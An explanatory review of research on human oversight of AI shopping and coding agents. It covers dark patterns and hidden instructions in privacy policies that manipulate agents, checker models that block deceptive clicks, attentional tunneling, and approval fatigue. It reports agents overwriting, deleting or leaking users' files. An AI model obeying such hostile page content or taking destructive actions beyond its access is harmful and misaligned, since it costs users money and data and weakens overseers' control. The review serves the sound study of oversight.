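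One of the screenshot-only agents, from OpenAI, often asked for permission before acting. Guo and colleagues had a second AI model answer for the user and told it to say yes. With its requests approved, the agent left preselected options in place about three quarters of the time.

### Why the agents' results differ so much

GPT-5, which both studies tested, fell for social proof in 88.6% of attempts in Cuvin and colleagues' study and 6.7% in Guo and colleagues' study. The tasks may explain much of the difference. Guo and colleagues gave specific instructions, and a popularity claim might appear next to an offer of a free trial unrelated to the task. One of Cuvin and colleagues' tasks was to buy the "best" air fryer. When the instruction is that vague, an agent can mistake a popularity claim for evidence that a product is the best one.

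Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Click That*, cite a third figure, from an environment called TrickyArena, where single dark patterns diverted agents from the task 41% of the time. An agent's value of f depends on the design, the website and how clearly the user has said what they want, so the same overseer can help on some shopping trips and get in the way on others.

### When people are the weaker side

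A human overseer can help only if they are strong where the agent is weak. The study of fine print by Chen and colleagues includes a case of the opposite. They made 234 hostile pages, six for each of 39 tasks taken from 19 real websites. Six agents worked through all the pages, and 39 people did six tasks each. Both groups received a fictional person's details and instructions to protect that person's privacy.

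On some pages, emotional language urged the user to switch on a paid VIP subscription. People did so 69% of the time, compared with 0% to 3% for the agents, which left the option alone because it wasn't part of the task. An overseer who took over on such a page would be more likely to sign up than the agent.

People also did badly with requests for private data. When forms asked for irrelevant sensitive information, such as a credit score to look up a flight, people supplied it 74% of the time. Five of the six agents did so 8% to 26% of the time, and only the Claude agent did as badly as people. Attacks that hid harmful instructions in a privacy policy succeeded on people 90% of the time and on agents 18% to 74% of the time. Operator had the lowest rate, partly because it often stopped early, completing fewer than half of the tasks with that attack.

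The most relevant result for shopping is unclear. One set of pages had a paid VIP subscription already switched on, and agents left it on 74% to 100% of the time. People left it on 76.9% of the time according to the paper's results table, but 35.9% according to its text, which describes people and agents as having complementary weaknesses. A person could catch nearly two thirds of the GPT-4o agent's failures on these pages if the lower figure is right, but less than a quarter if the higher one is.

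The higher figure is more plausible because the poster version by Chen and colleagues repeats it and it is closer to the results of other studies. In the work by Guo and colleagues, 56% of people fell for preselected options, and in the study by Tang and colleagues, 8 of the 12 people who worked alone left the data-sharing box ticked. People and agents are probably both susceptible to defaults, which sites can exploit without anyone clicking on anything misleading.

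Chen and colleagues also conclude that people trust agents too much, because 38 of the 39 participants accepted a malicious privacy policy. But the participants were doing the tasks themselves, without an agent. Their behaviour suggests that people don't read privacy policies, which is a problem for overseers too, but is different from trusting an agent too much.

### Do more capable agents need less watching?

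Cuvin and colleagues found that more capable agents were easier to manipulate. Across four sizes of Qwen-2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, the share of attempts in which the dark pattern worked rose from 38.5% for the smallest to 73.7% for the largest. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer raised its rate from 37.6% to 71.2%, but extra reasoning made no difference for o3.

In one example, Gemini closed a pop-up urging it to buy a particular air fryer. With little reasoning, it dismissed the pop-up as marketing and chose another product. With much more reasoning, it came back to the pop-up later, considered whether it might point to a good product, and bought the promoted air fryer.

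Part of the effect may simply be that some agents get lost before they reach the dark pattern. The smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7% of the tasks, and in about half of its attempts it neither reached the goal nor triggered the dark pattern.

Newer results suggest the opposite. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested agents, some running on OpenAI's 2026 models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, on nine simulated marketplaces. Each of the 52 standard tasks had exactly one product that best met the user's request. In one version of the marketplace, the researchers used eight kinds of steering at once, including sponsored placement, biased rankings, fees revealed late and popularity claims, while keeping the products and prices the same as in the other version.

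Steering cut the rate at which agents from five model families bought the best product from 78.6% to 17.3%. The strongest model in this comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell less, from 91.0% to 53.8% with little reasoning. On a set of 20 retail tasks with steering, more reasoning raised its rate from 51.7% to 90.0%. GPT-5.5 also improved with more reasoning, while every size of GPT-5 stayed at 0% with little reasoning. The link between capability and manipulation that Cuvin and colleagues found may therefore not hold for newer models.

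These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Li and colleagues counted choosing any product other than the best as a failure, even if it met every stated requirement. Their marketplace also never promoted the best product, which a real shop sometimes does.

A person overseeing the agent might not catch these failures. Five harder tasks used a much larger catalogue, with 2,112 products over 88 pages of results. On these, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product 90% of the time without steering and never in 50 attempts with it. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met all the requirements, so an overseer would have had no reason to object. To find the better product, they would have had to keep searching themselves, and few shoppers read 88 pages of results. Li and colleagues' main tests include only agents, so they provide no human rate for comparison.

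A person has a clearer advantage in knowing what they want. When the researchers asked for a laptop that was both light and long-lasting, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to treat whichever quality came first in the request as more important. Of the laptops it had looked at, it bought the one that was best on the first quality in 45 of 50 attempts with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. Someone who cares more about battery life would know that when overseeing their own purchase, even if they had never heard of dark patterns. But they can use that knowledge only if they see the alternatives the agent rejected.

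Better agents could also make human oversight harder to justify. Li and colleagues instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to identify the user's goal before browsing and check its decision before buying. These instructions raised its success rate on the five large-catalogue tasks from 0% to 80% without human oversight. As the agent's failure rate f falls, an overseer must make fewer mistakes to be worth having.

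### When the AI is better than the person

Research on people working with AI in other fields gives more reason to doubt that adding a person always helps. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as an overseer approves an agent's action.

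On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. Tang and colleagues compared people watching Operator with people working alone, the easier of these two baselines to beat.

The effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which did better alone. The combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

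Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks, a failure rate f of 27%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, which was 4 percentage points worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, which was 17 points better than the AI alone. The difference came from the people, who corrected more mistakes than they introduced with the birds but introduced more than they corrected with the reviews. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

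The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), have since updated the work for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so errors by the AI agents may remain. Although the update uses almost entirely different studies, it is not an independent replication.

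Neither analysis is about people supervising agents on misleading websites, and the results varied too much between experiments for the averages to predict how well one overseer will do. But they do give a reason to ask whether a person or the agent is better at resisting a particular design before putting the person in charge. The evidence from Cuvin and colleagues suggests that a person may be a good check on an agent like GPT-5 when a shop makes popularity claims, but the case is much weaker for hidden fees and preselected boxes.

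Splitting the work between people and AI might avoid some of the problem. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of the two did better when each handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis had only four such results, too few to show a clear effect. In both analyses, the experiments may have differed in other ways, so dividing the work may not explain the results.

### An overseer who can only stop the agent

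An obvious objection to the formula is that an overseer who can only stop the agent, and can't choose a different product or tick a box, can't turn a success into a failure. The reversal rate would then be zero, and the share of tasks that end in manipulation would be f(1 − c). That share can never be higher than f, so even a poor overseer could do no harm on this measure.

The harm then comes from tasks that never get done. Suppose an overseer stops half of an agent's failures and, by mistake, 5% of its good runs. With the agent that fails 2% of the time, the overseer would prevent 10 manipulations per 1,000 tasks and abandon 49 tasks that were going well. This is worthwhile only if being manipulated harms the user about five times as much as an abandoned task. An unwanted annual subscription might well do that much harm, but a slightly overpriced pack of paper towels probably wouldn't.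 With the agent that fails 30% of the time, the same overseer would prevent 150 manipulations and abandon only 35 good tasks, which is a much better tradeoff.

Zhang and colleagues tested an automated version of this arrangement. A second AI model checks each click the agent proposes and blocks any that don't look legitimate, so the agent has to find another way. They trained the checker with a penalty weight ten times as large for approving a deceptive click as for blocking a legitimate one, which is the same kind of trade-off between manipulation and lost work.

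One paper tested checkers with an agent running on UI-TARS, a model built to operate graphical interfaces. On 200 tasks, a small checker reduced how often the agent fell for a deceptive element from 23.5% to zero, but the agent also completed fewer tasks, down from 43.5% to 35.5%. With a larger checker, the agent was deceived in 1.5% of tasks and completed 58%. Stopping an agent doesn't have to reduce the number of tasks it finishes if whoever stops it has good judgement and the agent can try again. The exact figures need some caution because the paper gives a limit of three steps per task but reports averages of up to 29 for agents without a checker. They are also not an estimate of what a human overseer would achieve.

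A human overseer who stops an agent may end up doing the task themselves and facing the same manipulative design. Someone who still needs to look up their flight will probably open the page, fill in the form and see the VIP offer, which the agent would have ignored.

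## Attentional tunneling: seeing only what the agent does

People who would never accept a hidden charge can still let an agent pay it if they are looking elsewhere when it appears. Tang and colleagues concluded that something like this happened to the people who watched Operator, because they focused on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the website. The researchers call this attentional tunneling, a term from research on pilots.

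### What pilots miss with the runway in front of them

Wickens (2005), in *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*, treated tunneling as one reason people mismanage competing tasks. *A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing Attentional Tunneling* (Begault, Christopher and colleagues, 2016) quotes his definition, which is attending to one source of information, one explanation or one goal "for a duration that is longer than optimal", given the expected consequences of neglecting the others. The paper's example is the 1972 crash of Eastern Airlines flight 401, whose crew were so preoccupied with a landing gear problem that they ignored audible warnings about their descent.

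Under this definition, concentrating on one thing is tunneling only when there is a downside to ignoring the rest. An overseer who ignores an advert while the agent types in an address may be using their attention well.

The classic experiment tested head-up displays, which project flight information onto a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight to the runway. In *Cognitive issues in head-up displays*, Fischer, Haines and Price (1980) tested eight airline pilots in a Boeing 727 simulator, with low visibility, turbulence and wind shear. The pilots flew 18 approaches with the display and 13 with conventional instruments. When an obstacle unexpectedly appeared on the runway, they took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond with the display and less than two seconds without it, even though the display let them keep looking toward the runway.

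Eight pilots is a very small sample, and Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) point out in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* that the researchers did not test whether the results could be due to chance. When Wickens and colleagues pooled data from 25 simulator studies, they found that pilots missed 36% of unexpected events outside the window with a head-up display and 27% without one. For events inside the cockpit, the display made no reliable difference.

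However, the head-up display seemed to do harm only when pilots had already seen something go wrong. Pilots missed 40% of these later events with the display and 28% without it. For the first surprise, they missed 37% with the display and 48% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Wickens and colleagues suggest that some pilots without a head-up display had another absorbing display lower in the cockpit, which drew their eyes away from the window. Expecting trouble seemed to help, as pilots missed half of the outside events that were complete surprises but only 23% of later ones.

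An agent's clicks might hold an overseer's attention the way the display held the pilots'. But the pilots needed the information on the display to fly the plane, whereas an overseer can shop without following each click. If an overseer misses something, there are plausible explanations other than attentional tunneling.

### Other ways to miss the same item

Suppose an overseer watches an agent buy one pack of paper towels. The shop slips a second item into the basket at checkout, the agent pays for both, and the overseer doesn't object. Operator avoided this trap, but several other agents fell for it. The overseer's silence could have at least six causes.

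| Cause | What happened at the checkout | How researchers could recognise it | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentional tunneling | The overseer's eyes followed the agent's clicks and never reached the basket | The overseer misses the basket even on the first order | Showing changes to the basket beside the agent's current action |
| Complacency | After twenty correct orders, the overseer had stopped checking the basket | They checked it on early orders, and do so again after a visible mistake | Telling overseers how often the agent fails |
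| Automation bias | The overseer saw the second item and assumed the agent had a reason for it | They can name the item afterwards | Asking what should be in the basket before showing it |
| Vigilance decrement | The overseer's attention had faded after an hour of watching | Misses increase with time spent watching, even if the agent has made mistakes | Shorter periods of watching |
| Being out of the loop | The overseer saw both items but had lost track of the task | They can't explain how the second item got there | A short history of what the agent has done |
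| Not being shown | The basket was never on the screen | A screen recording doesn't include it | Showing the basket |

Complacency means monitoring a system less closely because it has been reliable. A vigilance decrement is a decline in people's ability to detect rare events during a long watch, and it can occur even if they don't trust the system. Being out of the loop, which Endsley and Kiris studied in 1995, is a problem of understanding in which someone who has not been doing the task may not know its current state or how to intervene.

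A remedy for one cause can be useless for another. Moving the basket to the middle of the screen would help an overseer who never looked at it, but not one who saw the extra item and trusted the agent. The causes can also combine. Wickens lists complacency among the conditions that produce tunneling, so twenty correct orders may have led the overseer to look only at the agent's clicks.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) separated some of these failures in people overseeing a coding agent. Each of 36 participants had the agent write six short Python functions. Two of the six had a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should have left a balance of zero.

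Participants failed to fix 43 of the 71 hidden defects. In 34 of those cases, they never produced evidence that would have revealed the defect. Many reran an existing example or asked the agent in general terms to check its work. In five cases, they produced the evidence but did not understand what it meant, and in four they recognised the defect but did not fix it.

Most of these failures came from looking in the wrong place. Few came from making no effort, since participants did some checking beyond the one required check in all but six of the 71 cases.

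Participants in the study may also have become complacent. When a hidden defect came straight after a task the agent had visibly failed, they fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. This may mean they quickly went back to trusting the agent, but the lower figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive.

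Halfway through the session, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of hidden defects before this feedback and 51% after it. The share who did extra checks hardly changed, but more of them recognised the defect. Everyone received the feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

### What people noticed while watching Operator

After each task, Tang and colleagues asked participants whether they had seen any deceptive design. Participants answered "No" for 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of the tasks they did alone. When supervising, they also gave the websites lower ratings for deceptiveness and for hiding the effects of their design.

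All of these websites contained a dark pattern, and even people working alone failed to report one most of the time. Supervision could account for only the extra seven percentage points.

Even those seven points may be due to chance. With about 176 answers in each condition, the gap amounts to about 12 answers. If all the answers were independent, the standard error would be about 5 points, and a gap at least that large would occur about 17% of the time if supervision made no difference. The answers were not independent, because each participant gave eight in each condition. A better test would compare each participant's answers in the two conditions, but Tang and colleagues do not report one.

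The question may also have meant something different to people who were watching, because it asked whether a website had tried to trick "you". When Operator ignored a countdown timer and bought another product, a participant could reasonably have felt that nobody had tried to trick them. Every website in the study also had dark patterns, so the results don't show how often people would have answered "Yes" on a website without them.

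The interviews are better evidence that people saw less while watching the agent. Four participants said they had paid attention only to the item the agent selected and had overlooked emotional language or scarcity claims on other products. Two others had looked only at the tab the agent opened. Another said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

But this may not always have been a mistake. If the agent has chosen staples with no scarcity claim, a warning that only two packs of another brand remain can't harm the user. By Wickens' definition, ignoring the warning is tunneling only if it has an expected cost, which here is close to zero.

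Users who don't notice the other products can accept a purchase they would otherwise reject. One participant accepted the trash bags Operator had chosen, but later went back to the website, thought the bags might be a smaller size, and decided they would not have chosen them. The agent may have avoided the misleading adverts and still bought something the user didn't want.

That participant changed their mind only after looking at the website directly, which suggests a simpler explanation than tunneling. People were watching a recorded video, so they couldn't scroll down or open another tab. If Operator never displayed a product, viewers couldn't see what the shop claimed about it.

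The researchers' notes on why overseers failed fit both explanations. They include three remarks about missing details in the reduced view, two about focusing on the agent's conversation instead of the website, and one about being less vigilant. Only the two about the conversation clearly describe misplaced attention. The 17 remarks about failing to notice a dark pattern because of the pace or the limits of the screen also fit both explanations, because participants could pause the video but couldn't make it show more of the website.

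An overseer in a live product has more options because they can take over and scroll through the page. But they would need some reason to think the agent had left out something important.

### How to tell not looking from not being shown

Tang and colleagues did not track participants' eye movements. An eye tracker combined with a screen recording would show whether a dark pattern appeared, how long it stayed visible and whether the person looked at it. In the paper towel example, if the basket never appeared on screen, the problem would be the display. If the basket stayed on screen for ten seconds and the overseer never looked at it, tunneling would be a plausible cause. If the overseer looked at the extra item and still approved the order, they may have trusted the agent too much or lost track of the task.

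Researchers would also need to ask people what they saw, because people can look straight at something without noticing it. Begault and colleagues connect tunneling to this effect, known as inattentional blindness. Their example is a well-known video in which a gorilla walks through a basketball game.

Eye tracking alone would not show that the agent caused an overseer to miss something, since people also overlook items in their baskets when they shop without an agent. To test whether the agent is the cause, researchers could show two groups the same pages for the same length of time, with the agent's cursor and the text describing its plan visible to only one group. If that group looked at the basket less often, the agent's activity would be the likely reason.

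A third group could watch the agent and also be free to scroll and open other tabs. If this group noticed many more dark patterns than people who saw only the video, the main problem would be the limited view. Some of the websites would also have to be free of dark patterns, so that researchers could count false alarms.

Three studies from 2026 recorded the gaze of people supervising machines, though none used a GUI agent. Dissanayake and colleagues had participants wear eye-tracking glasses. Across all the tasks with hidden defects, participants made 147 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one point) per minute when they fixed the defect and 167 when they didn't. But among the 16 people who fixed one hidden defect and missed another, the rate was about 7 per minute higher on the task where they succeeded. The overall pattern probably reflected differences between people, so an interface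 could not use fixation rate alone to tell whether an overseer is paying proper attention.

Knowing where people look would be more useful. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) divided the view of a robot's workspace into regions. When operators moved the arm with a joystick, they spent 32% of their gaze time on its moving end and 20% on the platform where they had to place a rock. With a system that let them supervise the arm using their gaze, they spent 8% on the moving end and 39% on the platform.

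Supervision can therefore shift attention from a machine's movements to the place where the result matters. Someone overseeing a shopping agent in this way would look at the basket more than the cursor. However, the operators had a reason to look at the platform that this overseer lacks, because they controlled the arm partly with their gaze.

A possible remedy is to alert people when they miss something. In *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), 25 military students supervised a simulated drone system while software tracked their gaze and displayed a conspicuous cue if they missed a critical change. Their performance improved significantly. Longer and more frequent looks at critical areas were associated with worse performance, perhaps because people who were struggling kept looking back. Looking longer at the right place therefore does not necessarily mean better oversight.

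To use this remedy for shopping, the software would have to identify which changes matter. It could easily compare the number of items in a basket with the user's instruction. Recognising a misleading sales claim is harder, and software that could do it reliably could warn the agent instead.

### Better results with less awareness

Participants in the study by Tang and colleagues avoided more dark patterns while watching Operator, even though they reported noticing fewer. This is possible because a good agent can protect an inattentive user. Suppose someone shopping alone notices 40% of dark patterns and falls for 28%. They then hand the shopping to an agent that falls for 10%, and stop looking at the websites. The share of dark patterns that work drops from 28% to 10%, although the user no longer notices any.

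On harder websites, where the agent falls for 70% of dark patterns, the same inattentive user would be much worse off. An overseer who caught half of the agent's failures without reversing any of its successes would reduce that rate to 35%. Inattention did little harm on the easier websites, so the user would have had no warning of how much it would do on the harder ones.

Users may not realise how much they are missing. Dissanayake and colleagues found that in 79% of the cases where participants failed to fix a hidden defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. An interface check that relies on overseers' own confidence would therefore miss most of these failures.

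However, overseers can sometimes correct manipulation without recognising it. Someone who wanted one pack of paper towels and sees two items in the basket can remove the second without wondering why the shop added it. One participant in the study by Tang and colleagues said they would have undone the change immediately because they meant to buy only one. The researchers recorded nine remarks from people working alone who avoided a dark pattern because the outcome didn't match what they intended. A question about deceptive websites is therefore a poor test of whether overseers would catch an extra item.

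Other dark patterns leave no obvious mismatch between the user's request and the result. An agent that buys paper plates because of a false sales claim has still bought what the user asked for, and one that leaves a data-sharing box ticked still completes the requested subscription. To catch these mistakes, the overseer has to see the claim, the box or the alternatives the agent passed over, which are easy to miss when watching only the agent's clicks.

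## Cognitive load and approval fatigue

An overseer can see a second pack of paper towels in the basket and still approve the order because they are busy reading the agent's plan, working out why it chose that brand, or dismissing the fortieth request of the day. So the third condition for useful oversight is that the overseer has enough attention left to judge what they see.

Cognitive load is the mental effort a task takes, which leaves less for anything else. It can be high from the first minute, such as when someone has to check ten pages of terms before approving a subscription. Approval fatigue builds up over many requests, as people take less care with each one even if all of them are easy. A simpler screen reduces the load of a single decision but does little for someone who has already answered fifty requests, and asking less often doesn't make a confusing screen easier to understand.

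### Measuring mental effort

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. The raw score is the average of the six ratings, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. The full version gives more weight to the items each person considers most important for the task.

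These ratings are easy to collect, but they depend on how people judge their own effort. Someone who approves everything unread may truthfully report that the work was easy.

Researchers can also give people a simple secondary task, such as pressing a key whenever they hear a tone. If people respond more slowly or miss more tones while watching an agent than while shopping without one, watching leaves them less spare attention. This method doesn't rely on people to rate their own effort, but the extra task adds some load.

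### Two panels to follow and reasons to guess

Tang and colleagues concluded that watching Operator increased cognitive load. They based this on interviews after each task and did not measure load. Eight of the 22 participants described switching back and forth between the panels showing the agent's plan and its actions, and often missing actions because the page changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to work out for themselves why the agent had made its choices. One asked why the agent had bought a particular product, and guessed that the product was the cheapest.

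Showing explanations on the page itself might reduce the switching, but it wouldn't stop the guessing unless the explanations included the agent's reasons. Tang and colleagues argue that people who were busy interpreting the agent paid less attention to the website, so they missed more dark patterns. That is plausible, and one way to test it would be to compare the 13 people who had to guess with the other nine.

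The interviews can't show that watching the agent was harder than shopping alone. People working alone had to compare products and fill in forms, and one participant said that leaving the typing to the agent would save a lot of time. Watching the agent may have taken less effort overall, even if the two panels were tiring to follow. NASA-TLX ratings from both conditions would have allowed a direct comparison.

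Giving overseers more of the agent's reasoning could also add to their load. One participant wanted the agent to highlight the important terms instead of showing "a long article" of its thoughts. When Salerno, Gao and colleagues surveyed software practitioners who use AI agents for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 42% said they sometimes cut short or skip reading an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

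### Low effort can mean poor checking

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured workload with NASA-TLX, but its participants approved individual actions instead of watching an agent work. Each of 80 volunteers made 12 decisions about an agent's requests involving email, documents and purchasing. Half of the requests would have broken a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user allowed only summary totals to go to an auditor, but the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows.

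Twenty of the volunteers saw an ordinary prompt with a short description of the action. They rated the workload at 27.3 on average, took a median of 16.3 seconds per decision, and approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions. Two other groups of 20 also saw the user's original instructions and a history of what the agent had done, in different layouts. Their workload ratings were 43.0 and 44.3, and their median times were 33.2 and 38.6 seconds. They approved 24.2% and 32.5% of the unsafe actions.

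The group whose prompt felt easiest let through more unsafe actions than the other two groups. Those two groups probably spent most of their extra effort reading evidence they needed. Switching between panels and guessing at reasons, by contrast, takes attention without helping anyone decide. An interface designed only to minimise effort could therefore make oversight worse.

People with the longer prompts also refused more harmless actions (12.5% and 14.2%, compared with 8.3% for the ordinary prompt). They only had to stay this careful for about 20 minutes. In everyday use, a busy person has more reason to skip a prompt that takes twice as long to read. Hossain and colleagues describe their analyses as exploratory, and with 20 people per group, the exact figures are uncertain.

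### How repetition wears down attention

Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 practitioners. One was quite concerned about an agent's requests at first, but "stopped caring" after it kept asking for similar permissions. Security researchers call this habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. People can also click "approve" quickly for two other reasons: they are tired of making decisions, or they have concluded that the agent is trustworthy.

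*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 experiment in which Bonnie Anderson and co-authors used functional MRI, a brain scan that tracks activity, to study how people responded to repeated security warnings. The brain habituated less when the warnings kept changing their appearance. A new colour or layout doesn't increase the danger, so people must have been tuning out the familiar look of a warning, and not only dismissing a risk they had judged to be low.

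Several of the same researchers later studied habituation over a longer period, using brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments. Salerno and colleagues cite that work as evidence that repeated exposure to warnings can reduce attention.

An agent's approval requests can easily produce habituation because they look alike. The one request that would share a user's data may appear in the same box, with the same button, as fifty harmless ones.

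### What developers do when requests are frequent

The best current evidence on frequent approvals comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer. One session can include hundreds of steps, and many products require the developer's approval before the agent runs a command or changes a file.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, mostly by overwriting, deleting or leaking them. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 205 come from issues filed on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

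The user's review of requests was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, which developers call "YOLO mode". In 31, including some of the same reports, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the use of automatic approval to fatigue, since developers would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. But knowing that a developer turned it on doesn't tell us why. They may have been exhausted, in a hurry, or confident in the agent.

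We also can't estimate from the reports how often approvals go wrong. People usually post about an agent when it has caused trouble, and a developer who refuses a harmful command has little reason to file a report. The 105 cases show that weak review can contribute to damage, but not how often reviewers catch harmful commands. And 83 of the 290 reports describe a flaw that nobody had shown to cause harm.

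In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of the 107 people who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully. In the interviews, one practitioner called manual approval exhausting, and another complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

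Salerno and colleagues suspect that more people have become careless than admit it. They recruited participants through their contacts and online communities, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners in general.

The same answers show that people relax more about some requests than others. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they take more care when an agent asks to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected.

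Wu and colleagues surveyed developers in August and September 2026 and kept responses from 203 of them, after discarding about two thirds of the submissions, mostly because people had completed them too quickly. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The rates for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

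Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were hardly more careful in reviewing its requests. Among them, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Similarly, a shopper might inspect the final basket closely but approve an earlier consent request with little scrutiny.

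In one survey, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of ten listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to admit approving code they didn't fully understand (correlation 0.22). This is consistent with load leading to worse approvals, but a single survey can't show which came first.

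This survey also does not show that people review requests less carefully as they pile up. Wu and colleagues list that as a hypothesis for future research, and they point out that approving a familiar or low-risk action without a close look can be reasonable.

### From terminal commands to shopping pages

Shopping agents usually ask for approval far less often than coding agents. A purchase might involve two or three requests, such as one to share an address and one to pay. Someone who shops with an agent a few times a week would probably take weeks or months to see as many requests as a developer sees in a day. We can't tell from the coding studies whether habituation builds up at that pace.

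Shopping requests are also easier to read. Most people understand a request to pay $12 for paper towels, while a long terminal command can confuse even a developer. But a payment request that is easy to approve may still leave out a ticked consent box.

Developers are more likely than shoppers to find out when they have approved something harmful. In 83% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user had noticed the damage, the user had noticed it immediately. That figure is probably too high for coding agents in general, since people rarely report damage they haven't noticed. Still, a missing file tends to cause trouble, and a developer who loses one may check the next request more carefully. A shopper whose data goes to an advertiser may never find out.

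Checking a shopping request can also expose the overseer to the dark pattern itself, a risk developers rarely face when checking a command.

### What one day of approvals might cost

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied people who don't work in software as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

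One group of 34 people had to approve every action. They took an average total of 142.1 seconds to review 18 requests, or about 8 seconds each. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. Blocking wasn't clearly right for one of the actions counted as going too far, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. Thirty of the 34 people allowed it. Excluding that call, the group blocked 67.6% of the actions that went too far.

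A second group had only 10 requests to answer because an AI model had approved the other actions. All seven excessive actions were among the 10, but this group blocked slightly fewer of them (53.9%). Reducing the number of requests didn't make people more careful in a short session. The study took about 11 minutes, so it can't show how people would handle a full day of requests.

The table illustrates a longer day. The 8 seconds and the 60% catch rate in the first row come from Yan's results, and all other inputs are assumptions. The agent makes 60 requests, six of which would complete a manipulation, and the overseer becomes quicker and less careful as the day goes on.

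| Requests | Seconds for each | Total time | Manipulations | Catch rate | Expected number caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 8 | 2 min 40 s | 2 | 60% | 1.2 |
| 21–40 | 5 | 1 min 40 s | 2 | 40% | 0.8 |
| 41–60 | 3 | 1 min | 2 | 20% | 0.4 |
| Whole day | – | 5 min 20 s | 6 | 40% | 2.4 |

If the overseer had stayed as careful as at the start, they would have spent 8 minutes and caught 3.6 manipulations. Fatigue saves them less than 3 minutes, and they miss 1.2 more manipulations. If they also refuse 6% of the harmless requests, as people did in Yan's study, they block about three actions they wanted.

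Each request also interrupts whatever the person was doing, and these interruptions probably take more time than the reading. If it takes 30 seconds to get back to the task, 60 requests add half an hour. The interruptions take just as long when the person stops reading the requests properly. With interruptions included, the person spends about 10.5 minutes for each manipulation they catch in the first 20 requests, and 27.5 minutes for each one in the last 20.

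Suppose the agent asked only 20 times and the overseer kept a catch rate of 60%. If those 20 requests included all six manipulations, the overseer would catch 3.6. If they included only three, the overseer would catch 1.8, fewer than the tired overseer caught across all 60 requests. In this example, asking less often helps only if the remaining requests include more than four of the six manipulations.

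The example may overstate the catch rate for dark patterns. Yan's participants saw a plain description of each action, including any amount or recipient. If the approval requests left out the misleading element, the catch rate would be lower from the start.

### Fatigue or justified trust

Salerno and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. Users may approve this many because nearly all the prompts are harmless, in which case careful users would also approve most of them.

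Other evidence fits this explanation. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.0% said they were more likely to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor because of experience or reputation. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. These users may have stopped reading requests because they prefer to watch the work itself. When an agent rarely fails, checking every request can also take more effort than it saves.

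An approval rate doesn't measure how well users catch harmful requests. Suppose a user approves 930 of 1,000 requests, and 30 of the 1,000 are harmful. The approval rate is 93% whether the 70 refusals include all 30 harmful requests or none of them.

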